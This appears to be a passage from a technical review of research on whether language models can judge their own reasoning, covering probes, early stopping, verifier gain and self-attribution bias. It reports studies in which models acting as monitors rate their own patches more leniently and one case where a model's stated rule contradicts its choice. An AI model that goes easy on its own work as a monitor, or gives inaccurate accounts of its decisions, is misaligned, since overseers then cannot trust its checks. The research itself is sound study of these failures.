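The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, self-probes did better than outside probes in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. When a larger Qwen model was added to the outside predictors, the self-probes' advantage was 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers of the network. Self-probes still had no advantage in mathematics, and outside probes often did better on GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems.

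Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, but this is the share of the remaining room for improvement:

(self − outside) / (1 − outside).

For Gemma on TriviaQA, an advantage of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the gap, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outside probe and 0.53 for the self-probe. The same calculation puts all nine self-probes between about 0.50 and 0.57, and none exceeds 0.6 at its best layer. The self-probes do better than the outside probes on these questions, but only slightly better than guessing.

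The disagreement test also overstates how useful the advantage would be in practice. An outside probe learns from all the training questions that signs of the outside model's success usually mean the other model will succeed too. On the disagreement subset, one model always fails where the other succeeds, so those signs lead the probe to the wrong prediction. The gap is still good evidence that each model has some information specific to itself, but most of the advantage disappears on the mixture of questions a deployed judge sees. Because the test would tend to reveal an advantage, the absence of one in mathematics is more convincing.

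The difference between subjects plausibly arises because a model's ability to recall an obscure fact depends on what it happened to learn, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself. In factual tasks, the self-probe's advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew starting at about layers 10 to 15, which fits the idea that it reflects the retrieval of a stored fact. However, the probes could not detect doubts that might arise midway through a long derivation.

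### Explaining a decision is a different ability

Models do seem to have useful private information about how they make decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

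gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

To test whether this depended on self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations gave gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger, or about 0.5 to 1.5 points of prediction accuracy, since the predictors were initially wrong on roughly a third of cases. Some of this advantage may come from the reasoning trace, which the outside explainer did not have, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which have no separate reasoning phase.

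This doesn't conflict with the results on correctness. An explanation can reveal that a model relies heavily on a patient's age, which helps predict its next answer whether or not age should count that much. Judging correctness requires knowing whether the rule is a good one, and a model may describe a bad rule perfectly.

The explanations aren't always accurate either. Between 5% and 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and said that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women swapped places, it steered the car into the men.

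### What hidden states contain during reasoning

The studies closest to the stopping problem examine the model while it reasons. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split reasoning traces into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another language model mark the intermediate answer in each chunk as right or wrong. They trained a probe to predict that mark from the hidden state at the end of the chunk.

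On MATH problems, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached an AUROC of 0.84 with a calibration error of only 0.03. The paper also reports an AUROC above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, but that test set contained only 104 chunks from 25 problems. It describes calibration errors as below 0.1, although several that it lists are between 0.10 and 0.14.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict correctness before the model had written its next answer. The probe was 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% at the midpoint and 79% at the end. About 77% of the intermediate answers were correct, so a rule that always predicted "correct" would have beaten the probe until near the end. They had trained the probe to give extra weight to wrong answers, which lowers its accuracy but makes it better at catching mistakes. There is probably some early signal, but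 these accuracies don't show how strong it is.

Using the probe to stop the 8-billion-parameter model saved 19% of the tokens with accuracy unchanged at 88.6%, or 24% with accuracy at 88.2%. At a lower threshold, the model was 87.4% accurate, about five points better than when it was stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers at a similar length. Running a probe takes very little extra computation, because the model has already computed its hidden states. But a probe trained on logic puzzles gave poorly calibrated scores in mathematics, so each new subject may need its own labelled data.

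Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether they are right but fail to use this information. Their experiment supports the claim that the information is present, but it doesn't show that it is available only to the model, because no other model read the same chunks and made the same predictions. An outside observer could also notice a visible mistake or a successful check in the trace. Continued reasoning doesn't prove that the model ignores the information either, since ordinary training gives it little reason to stop at 90% confidence if more checking might raise that figure.

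There is some evidence that models do use such signals. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They found that disabling as few as three attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text, could stop the model from verifying its answers. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because disabling the heads changes what the model does. In Countdown, however, checking an answer mostly means comparing a result with a target, and both appear in the text.

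### The closing marker and early decisions

A model's own output probabilities also carry information about when to stop. For example, the end-of-thinking marker ranks top in Huang and colleagues' search method, whose final version is called SAGE. To test whether the rank matters, they ran a version that chose which traces to keep by the probability of the latest token alone, instead of the average over the whole trace. Its accuracy on 100 MATH-500 problems was 79%, because the search often ended too soon. Accuracy rose to 89% when they accepted the marker only if it ranked in the top half of the candidates. The same requirement made almost no difference to the original search, because the marker already ranked high there.

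A model could rank the marker first at a given point and still usually continue past it, because the top-ranked token can have a low probability. If the marker has a probability of 30% and every other candidate has less, ordinary sampling will continue the reasoning seven times out of ten. DEER-2, the exit rule based only on the marker, uses the same signal but tests it just after a trial answer.

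Models can learn to act on this preference. Huang and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning in which two of every eight sampled traces came from the search. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model using ordinary sampling scored 93.0% on MATH-500 with 2,141 tokens. The same training without the search gave 92.0% with 3,219 tokens. The model may have learned to reason more concisely as well as to judge better when to stop.

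In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on its answer by ending its reasoning trace after every sentence and recording what it would have answered. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

That average combines very different results across tasks. When the model had to choose a software tool, its first choice was also its last in about 98% of cases. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, its answer stayed the same throughout in only 19% of cases, or 24% if quickly reversed changes are ignored. So on most mathematics problems, the model didn't decide on its answer before it began to reason, although 43% of its reasoning came after the last change.

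Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's current answer would match its final one. Using the probe to decide when to stop saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two points. On the numerical problems, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about four points. A single probe trained on all the tasks did about as well as separate probes for each task. The researchers compared the probes only with stopping at random points, so any advantage over DEER or an outside reader is unknown.

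### Information that a model can't report

A signal in the network is useful for in-place or separate-context self-judgement only if the model can express it when asked. A probe doesn't need the model to express the signal, because engineers train the probe to pick it out. A successful probe is therefore evidence that the network contains the information, but not that the model will report it when asked a question such as "How confident are you?"

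Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the gap can be large. Without extra training, Llama3-70B's P(True) scores for its own answers had an AUROC of 0.584, only a little better than guessing. Fine-tuning the model on its own record of right and wrong answers raised the AUROC to 0.788. Some of that improvement may be new knowledge, since the training examples show which kinds of questions Llama gets wrong. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-8B, which reached 0.794 without training and 0.835 with it.

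Tan and colleagues found a similar gap when a model had to decide whether to reason at all. On GPQA-Diamond, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 47.5% when it always reasoned. Asking the model whether each question needed reasoning saved 18% of the tokens but reduced accuracy to 38.9%. A threshold on the entropy of an immediate trial answer saved 21% and kept accuracy at 48.0%. With similar savings, the two methods differed by 18 correct answers out of 198. In this case, the model's probabilities contained useful information that its reply did not. However, the savings from internal signals were erratic, as DEER's threshold cut 45% of the tokens on AIME with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 3% with the 7-billion one.

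Longer reasoning may make a model's reports of its confidence less accurate. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models tend to be overconfident, and become more so as they reason for longer. This is a particular problem for stopping rules that rely on repeatedly asking the model for a score, because a rising score could reflect the length of the trace as well as the quality of the answer. The finding can be compatible with Zhang and colleagues' well-calibrated probes, because those were trained on labelled answers to estimate how often a given internal state accompanies a correct answer. A model asked for a score has not been calibrated in this way unless someone has trained it to give one.

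For mathematics, the evidence so far gives little reason to have a model judge its own trace on the grounds that it has private knowledge. A probe can still be worthwhile because it takes little compute. Its access to hidden states may also become more valuable, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and a judge that reads only the text then has less evidence.

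## The same work judged as one's own and as someone else's

A model with no private knowledge of its own correctness could still judge its own work poorly if it is lenient towards whatever it seems to have written. Several experiments test this by giving a judge the same work more than once and changing only the apparent author. Models tend to rate work more favourably, and less accurately, when it appears in the conversation as their own output. In the most relevant experiment, moving the work to a new prompt largely solved the problem, even though the same model judged it. All of these experiments used finished work, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model judges a trace it is still writing.

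### Rating a patch in three places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models try to fix issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. They chose issues that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches (proposed code changes) would be plausible. Each model wrote a patch in one attempt and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. The model gave this rating in the same response as the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new context where the patch appeared in a user's message as a proposed solution.

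| Where the model rates its patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| New context | 0.99 | 1 |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |

Each pair has one patch that passes the tests and one that fails. Khullar and colleagues give no margins of error, but one of their charts of patch ratings has a sample of 250. If the AUROCs come from that many patches, half of them failing, the two lower values each have a standard error of about 0.02. The drop from 0.99 would then be far too large to be chance, but the gap between 0.89 and 0.92 could easily be noise.

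The AUROC fell because the extra leniency went mostly to bad patches. Suppose a failing patch scores 3 in a new context and 6 as the model's own work, while a passing patch goes from 8 to 8.5. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 2.5, so ordinary variation in the ratings will put more failing patches above passing ones. If every score rose by two points, the ranking would stay the same and a higher cutoff would fix the problem. The scale's upper limit may cause part of the uneven rise, since a patch that already scores 9 has little room to go up.

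The AUROC of 0.99 needs some caution because Khullar and colleagues report it for two different setups. In one passage, it is for a model that rates its own patches in a new context. In another, it is for a judge that rates a different model's patches in the same-turn and later-turn formats, and they name one model as the judge in the text and another in a figure caption. Both results could be 0.99, but the value is surprisingly high for a judge that can't run the code.

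A reader raised a related doubt in the comments on *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong. Even in a new context, patches from different models got similar average scores, and most judges scored GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. This is odd, because judges that separate passing from failing patches almost perfectly should favour the stronger model. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than the exact AUROCs.

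### What the new context changes

The new-context prompt is a request to rate "a proposed code patch". In the later-turn version, the patch is in the model's own previous message and the user asks for a rating of "the above patch". The two versions therefore differ in the patch's apparent author, its position and the wording of the request.

It is also somewhat unclear how neutral the new-context prompt was. Khullar and colleagues tried versions that credited the patch to another model or asked for an objective or fair judgement. These changes made little difference, so the team kept the wording closest to the other two formats. However, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, apparently an earlier version of the study, compared a model's ratings of its own actions with its ratings of the same actions "supposedly written by another model". A caption in the LessWrong summary also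 calls the baseline "other-attributed". If the final prompt did name another author, the scores could differ partly because models mark other models' work more harshly. That would matter less for the AUROCs, which depend only on how the scores are ranked.

Khullar and colleagues swapped patches between models to check whether the wording was responsible. When they put another model's patch in the judge's earlier turn, the inflation was usually much smaller or absent. If the later-turn format alone raised scores, it would have raised these too.

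The same model scored the same patch lower in a new context, so the bias can't come only from the model repeating its original misunderstanding of the issue. In this setting, the full effect seems to occur only when the model really wrote the patch and the conversation presents it as the model's own. One LessWrong reader wondered whether the cause was seeing the patch twice in the same context or having gone through the process of writing it. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

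Merely stating who wrote the patch had little effect. When new-context prompts credited a patch to the judge, to another model or to nobody, each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger budget for hidden reasoning did not consistently shrink the bias. Both tests used ratings of security risk instead of correctness, and the reasoning test covered only one model.

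### When a label alone shifts the score

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that a label alone can shift scores. To avoid recognisable writing styles, they had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

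For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, each with one of its own selections and one from another model that it had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored every selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", regardless of who had made it. Chae and colleagues fitted this model to the scores:

score = β₀ + β₁ × label + β₂ × author + β₃ × (label × author) + judge + selection.

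The label and author terms compare "own" with "other", and the last two terms adjust for how strict each judge is and how good each selection is. The estimated effect of the label, β₁, was 0.43 points. The real author (0.02 points) and the accuracy of the label (−0.01 points) made almost no difference.

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six scored work higher when it was labelled "own" and lower when it was labelled "other", as Gemini does in this table. The other four followed different patterns.

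| Judge | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28, so roughly two-thirds of the effect came from harsher marking of work credited to another model. An engineer who tells a model that its own reasoning came from someone else may therefore get a score that is biased downward.

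No selection of story ingredients is objectively right, so the experiment can't show which label makes a judge more accurate. If a label shifted every score equally, a different threshold could correct for the shift. The same-turn and later-turn ratings of patches are a more serious problem because they made it harder to tell good work from bad.

### Why the two studies differ on labels

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of Chae and colleagues' scale, and half a point is 5% of the range of the ten-point scale that Khullar and colleagues used. With 4,800 labelled evaluations, Chae and colleagues could detect a shift that Khullar and colleagues would have treated as small.

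The task probably matters too. Story ingredients have no correct answer, which leaves more room for a label to influence the score. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. The label gave no clear advantage on the qualities closest to whether a proposal would work: it had no reliable effect on expected effectiveness and lowered feasibility by 0.12.

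Both studies put the labelled work in a user's message, so position in the conversation doesn't explain why they differ. Position may explain why labels had less effect on patches than the later-turn format did. A label is only a statement about who wrote something, while text in the model's earlier turn is part of the conversation that the model has to continue.

A label can also affect answers to questions that have a correct answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with their reasoning modes switched off. After a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option. The same model had written the argument on instruction in a separate session. On average, models abandoned the correct answer 48.7% of the time when the argument had no stated author and 55.7% of the time when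 it was labelled as the model's own earlier output.

The rate rose for every model, by 18.7 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model but by less than one point for two others. Some of the increase may be a reasonable response to misleading information. The note tells the model that it once argued for a different answer to the same question, which is a reason for doubt, but not that it was instructed to do so.

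### Preferring one's own work can be justified

Self-attribution bias is different from self-preference, in which a model favours its own output over that of other models. Self-preference involves different pieces of work, so a strong model that picks its own answer may simply be picking the better one. In self-attribution bias, the work stays the same, so its quality can't explain a change in the rating.

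Chae and colleagues' unlabelled scores show how easily a judge can appear to favour its own selections when they are simply good. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than those of other models, the largest gap of any judge, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. At the other extreme, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than those of other models.

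After accounting for each judge's strictness and the selections' quality, Chae and colleagues estimated an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to almost zero when they excluded two judges that gave most selections nearly the same scores. But an analysis that kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them gave a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.44, so a modest average preference remains possible.

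The LessWrong summary of the patch experiment likewise reports that models judging in a new context are little more lenient towards their own patches than towards other patches. If that holds more widely, a new context already removes most of the favouritism, and using another model as the judge would remove little more. A verifier from another model family could still help because it may not make the same mistakes.

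### The same error in two messages

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in the model's own reply and in the user's message. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model's reply already contains the wrong answer, 3. The model ends its reply there. When the wrong answer is in the user's message instead, the model explains that the answer is 2.

The benchmark has three sets of problems: trivial questions, school mathematics with a planted reasoning error, and harder mathematics with real errors from model-written solutions. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 models without a reasoning phase.

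| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's own output | Own output, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

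For the school mathematics averages, this is 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. Across models and problem sets, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

The test measures whether a model corrects an error unprompted, not how well it judges work when asked. When the error is in a user's message, the model has to reply and can simply solve the problem itself, whereas an error in its own output comes where an answer would normally end, so stopping is a natural next step. This difference may explain why planted errors that the model didn't write produced a large gap here, while another model's patches produced little inflation in Khullar and colleagues' ratings.

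Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate who wrote the error from its position in the conversation, and calls the combination a difference in conversational role. To test whether a model's internal representation of this role affects correction, Tsui measured the average difference between a model's activations in the two conditions. When Tsui subtracted three times that difference from Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it processed an error in its own output, the model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. Accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in a user's message, so the subtraction closed only part of the gap. Tsui ran the test on only two small models.

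Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did slightly better on both sets of mathematics problems when the error was in its own output. Reasoning models often begin a correction with "Wait", and adding that word to the output of ordinary models reduced their blind spot by 89.3%. DEER and DTSR make many of their checks at "Wait", when a model may already be questioning its work. The blind spot measured in ordinary models may therefore be a poor guide to how a reasoning model judges its trace at those points.

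Tsui also tested three small models on mistakes they had made and left uncorrected in their own answers. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models might have made some of those corrections on any second attempt. Many of the remaining mistakes may reflect gaps in the models' knowledge, which a new prompt can't fix.

### A similar experiment with people

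In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had human participants solve five logic problems, explain their answers and then evaluate explanations that supposedly came from other people. One of these was secretly the participant's own. About half later said they had noticed, and the main analysis left them out. In two experiments, 56% and 58% of the rest rejected their own explanation.

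They were also better at telling good arguments from bad ones. In the first experiment, they rejected 66% of their arguments for invalid answers and 41% of those for valid ones. In the second experiment, when they could revise a quick first answer while writing their argument, they were about as likely to abandon a valid answer as an invalid one.

However, to hide the swap, the researchers also told participants that they had originally given a different answer. The argument therefore seemed both to come from someone else and to support a conclusion they disagreed with. People usually examine an argument more closely when they disagree with its conclusion, so disagreement could explain some or all of the effect.

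### From finished work to unfinished reasoning

The ratings of patches are the best evidence here that moving work to a new context improves a model's judgement of it. They also suggest that DTSR doesn't need to attribute the reasoning to someone else, since the gain came from a new prompt and authorship labels made little difference. But these findings may not apply to unfinished traces. A finished patch has either passed its tests or failed them, while an unfinished trace can contain a mistake that the model will correct in the next paragraph, or contain no mistakes and still be far from an answer.

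The judge also had different material to read. When reasoning models wrote the patches, Khullar and colleagues removed the reasoning before asking for a rating. A model that rates its own trace in place can read every doubt and failed attempt in it, which might make it more critical or lead it to repeat the same mistake.

If models are as lenient towards unfinished reasoning as they are towards their own patches, in-place ratings should make them stop too early. The in-place version of DTSR stopped too early in the replays but late in the original experiment, so leniency can't explain both results.

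A more direct test would have a model score the same unfinished traces in their original context, in a new prompt that names no author, and in new prompts that label them as the model's own or as someone else's. Repeating the test with another model's traces would show whether actual authorship matters. In every version, the researchers would need to check the scores against whether the answer at that point was correct, because a new prompt improves the model's judgement only if it raises the AUROC.

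## Checking by the same model, a related model or an unrelated one

A new prompt can make a model judge its own work more strictly, but it can't correct an error the model learned in training. A model that learned a formula with the wrong sign will use it to solve a problem and accept it when checking the solution, even if the solution is presented as someone else's. A judge from another model family may have learned the right formula, or it may have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

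In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models as solvers and judges. They found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when the solver and the judge came from different families. This pattern is plausible, but their averages probably exaggerate the difference.

### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A judge then accepts 95% of the correct answers, along with any wrong answers it fails to catch.

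| Errors the judge misses | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 760 | 60 | 92.7% |
| 70% | 760 | 140 | 84.4% |
| None | 760 | 0 | 100% |

A judge can miss most of a solver's errors because it shares the solver's misconceptions, even if it catches most other errors. For example, if four in seven of the solver's errors come from a shared misconception, and the judge accepts all of those but catches 70% of the rest, it misses 4/7 + (3/7 × 0.3) = 70% of the errors overall.

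When a checker decides when to stop, accepting an answer ends the reasoning, so a missed error usually becomes a wrong final answer. Rejecting a correct answer mostly just uses extra tokens, since the model normally keeps that answer if it continues. Blind spots that the checker shares with the model therefore harm accuracy more than they increase token use.

Asking the same judge several times doesn't solve this problem. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, that more samples can reduce random variation but leave a shared systematic error unchanged. Five copies of a judge might catch a slip that one copy overlooked, but all five could still accept the same misconception.

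A sound verifier is a judge that never accepts a wrong answer, such as the program that multiplies 997 by 333. A second language model is also an outside judge, but it can accept wrong answers, so results for programs and formal checkers don't show how well it will do.

### Early work on self-correction

Research on self-checking began with the simpler question of whether a model can fix its mistakes when asked to look again. Cai and colleagues cite two well-known sceptical papers, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) and *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024). In their summary of the evidence, even large models may fail to revise wrong reasoning without reliable outside feedback. But they stress that these findings apply to particular models, prompts and tasks, and don't prove that models can never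 correct themselves.

Reliable feedback in these experiments indicates whether the model's answer contains a mistake and may also indicate where to look for it. Without feedback, the model has to determine both itself, and if it wrongly flags a correct answer, its second attempt can be worse than its first.

Later work measured the checking step on its own. The *generation-verification gap* is the improvement in a model's results when a verifier filters its answers. According to Lu and colleagues, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that this gap grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining, which suggested that stronger models would benefit more from checking themselves. *Mind the Gap* mostly had each model check its own answers, and it tested only base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants or reasoners.

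### Thirty-seven models as solvers and judges

Lu and colleagues extended the comparison to different pairs of models. They used 37 Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Sixteen were base models, and 21 had gone through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. The main comparisons used the post-trained models.

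The nine benchmarks were school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and AIME), four sets of questions on science, social science and common sense, and three types of generated problem (Sudoku, logic formulas and 4 × 4 matrix multiplication). Each judge received a problem and an answer, with instructions to act as a teacher assessing a student. It reasoned step by step before choosing "correct" or "incorrect".

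The prompt was the same whichever model had written the answer. A model checking its own work did so in a separate context, with the work credited to a student. Position in the conversation and authorship labels therefore can't explain why self-checking did worse, although a model might still recognise its own style.

Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of a judge with *verifier gain*, which compares the accuracy of accepted answers with the solver's accuracy:

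gain = *ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)*f*) − *a*

Here *a* is the solver's accuracy, *p* is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and *f* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the example above, the gain is 12.7 percentage points if the judge misses 30% of errors and 4.4 points if it misses 70%. The judges' accuracies, 90% and 82%, understate this difference. A judge that accepted everything would be 80% accurate but produce no gain.

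Verifier gain is meant to predict what happens when a solver keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. The prediction can be too optimistic if errors are concentrated on certain problems. Suppose the solver almost always solves 80% of the problems and almost never solves the other 20%. After a single round, 92.7% of the answers the judge accepts are correct. But if the solver keeps retrying, the judge will eventually accept a wrong answer to nearly every hard problem, and accuracy will stay close to 80%.

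Lu and colleagues treat the gain as an upper limit. They tested it on 144 solver–judge pairs, with up to ten attempts per problem, and found that it correlated with the actual improvement, more strongly after ten attempts than after three. This supports using the gain to rank pairs of models but not to forecast the exact improvement.

The main pattern was as follows.

| Who judges the answer | Verifier gain | Wrong answers accepted as judges get better at solving |
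|---|---|---|
| The same model | Smallest | More |
| Another model from the same family | Larger | More |
| A model from a different family | Largest | Slightly fewer |

Better solvers did not gain more from checking themselves. Self-checking added almost nothing for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the strongest families in the study. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models benefited more, which may explain why *Mind the Gap* reached a more hopeful conclusion.

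Post-training seemed to widen the difference between self-checking and checking another family's work. It raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The trained models accepted more wrong answers when judging their own work, and their verifier gain fell. The gain rose when they judged answers from other families, especially for Qwen3.

### Why stronger models gain less from checking themselves

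Lu and colleagues think judges favour solutions that resemble their own. To test this, they took the three smallest post-trained models in each family and used an embedding model to measure how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were. The more similar the solver's and judge's solutions were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, both within families and across them. Across families, greater similarity also meant a smaller gain.

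On a second measure of similarity, based on the probability the judge assigned to the solver's text, greater similarity across families also went with more false acceptances and a smaller gain from checking. Within families, greater similarity went with more false acceptances too, but the gain rose very slightly. Gains within families were small to begin with, so the evidence that similarity reduces the benefit comes mainly from comparisons across families.

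A second explanation is that strong reasoning models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a reasoning model has already caught the mistakes it can recognise, those left for another check will mostly be ones it can't.

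This second explanation matters for early exit because a judge that stops a trace partway through may find mistakes that the model would have caught a few paragraphs later. Lu and colleagues gave their judges only finished answers. Self-checking could therefore be more useful during reasoning than these results suggest, provided that the judge can distinguish an unresolved mistake from a step that still needs work.

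The averages are also hard to compare, because a strong model that checks itself has few errors to find, but when it checks other families, it also judges answers from weaker solvers. Verifier gain depends heavily on the share of wrong answers, even if the quality of the judging stays the same. The table below uses a judge that always accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones.

| Solver's accuracy | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain |
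|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.0% | 26.0 points |
| 80% | 92.7% | 12.7 points |
| 95% | 98.4% | 3.4 points |

The same effect can lower self-checking gains after post-training, since a better solver leaves less room for improvement. It doesn't directly explain why judges accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. But that share doesn't measure bias alone, because a strong solver's remaining mistakes tend to be on hard problems, where any judge would find them harder to spot.

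A fairer test would keep the solver's answers fixed and compare judges of similar ability. Xiao and colleagues came close to this by having two models judge both themselves and each other. Their result agrees in direction with Lu and colleagues', but self-judgement did only slightly worse than judgement by the other model.

Two details of the set-up could also affect the size of the gap. Lu and colleagues discarded outputs without a boxed final answer, including any cut off at 8,192 tokens, which probably removed some difficult cases. The four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so some of the cross-family pairs consist of two Qwen-based models. If shared pretraining leads models to miss the same errors, truly unrelated judges might do better than the averages show.

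### When checking is easier than solving

Checking an answer is much easier than finding it when there is a simple test. To check a completed Sudoku, a judge looks for repeated numbers in each row, column and box and compares the given cells with the original puzzle, without working out how anyone found the missing numbers. To check a proposed solution to a logic formula, the judge puts in the values and sees whether every part is true.

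When a problem is small, finding a solution can be about as easy as verifying one. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy six clauses. The variable *d* appears in all six, so setting it to true solves the whole problem.

There is no useful shortcut for checking matrix multiplication at the size tested. Each of the 16 numbers in the result comes from four multiplications and a sum, and the obvious way to check them is to repeat those calculations. Answers to factual questions can be even harder to check. A judge that hasn't learned who wrote a book can't tell whether an answer names the right author, however carefully it reads the answer.

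The results roughly followed this pattern, with higher verifier gains on Sudoku, logic formulas, GSM8K and AIME than on matrix multiplication and the knowledge tests. Mathematics problems often allow partial checks, such as substituting a result into an equation, but these checks can miss a misreading of the question. A judge that misreads it in the same way as the solver will find the arithmetic correct.

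Lu and colleagues also compared judges' accuracy with solvers' accuracy on each task, but this is a less reliable guide than verifier gain to whether checking is easier than solving. If solvers get only 20% of problems right, a judge that rejects every answer is 80% accurate without being able to check anything. That judge would show no verifier gain because it accepts no answers. The results apply to ordinary models given a prompt, not to verifiers trained for a specific task such as checking proofs.

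### Knowing the answer is not enough

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Before You Judge* that when judging requires knowledge, choosing the best solver as the judge is less dependable than it might seem. They had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and then judge three other models' answers to the same questions. Those three were a Ministral and two Llamas.

Models that solved more questions were generally better judges. This could simply mean that stronger models are better at most things, so Lin and colleagues also looked at individual questions. Let *G* record whether the judge solved a question itself, *J* whether it judged the other model's answer correctly, and *A* whether that answer was right. They calculated

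*r*(*G*, *J* | *A*) = (*r*(*G*, *J*) − *r*(*G*, *A*) *r*(*J*, *A*)) / √((1 − *r*(*G*, *A*)²)(1 − *r*(*J*, *A*)²)),

where each *r* on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the three. The result is a partial correlation, which measures the link between solving and judging after removing the linear effect of whether the other model was right. That adjustment is necessary because the judges found correct answers much easier to classify than wrong ones.

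Across 11 judges and three representative datasets, 25 of the 33 partial correlations were below 0.3, and none reached 0.5. Some judges answered a question correctly on their own but still accepted a wrong answer to it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when judging wrong answers to questions they had solved themselves.

Each of the 11 judges accepted too many answers as correct, exceeding the share that were right by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points. The three most lenient were Mistral Large 2, Mistral Medium 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, all related to models that had written the answers. The four Llama and Mistral judges averaged an excess of about 20 points, compared with 15 for the seven Google models. This is consistent with family bias, though the Google models may instead have been better judges.

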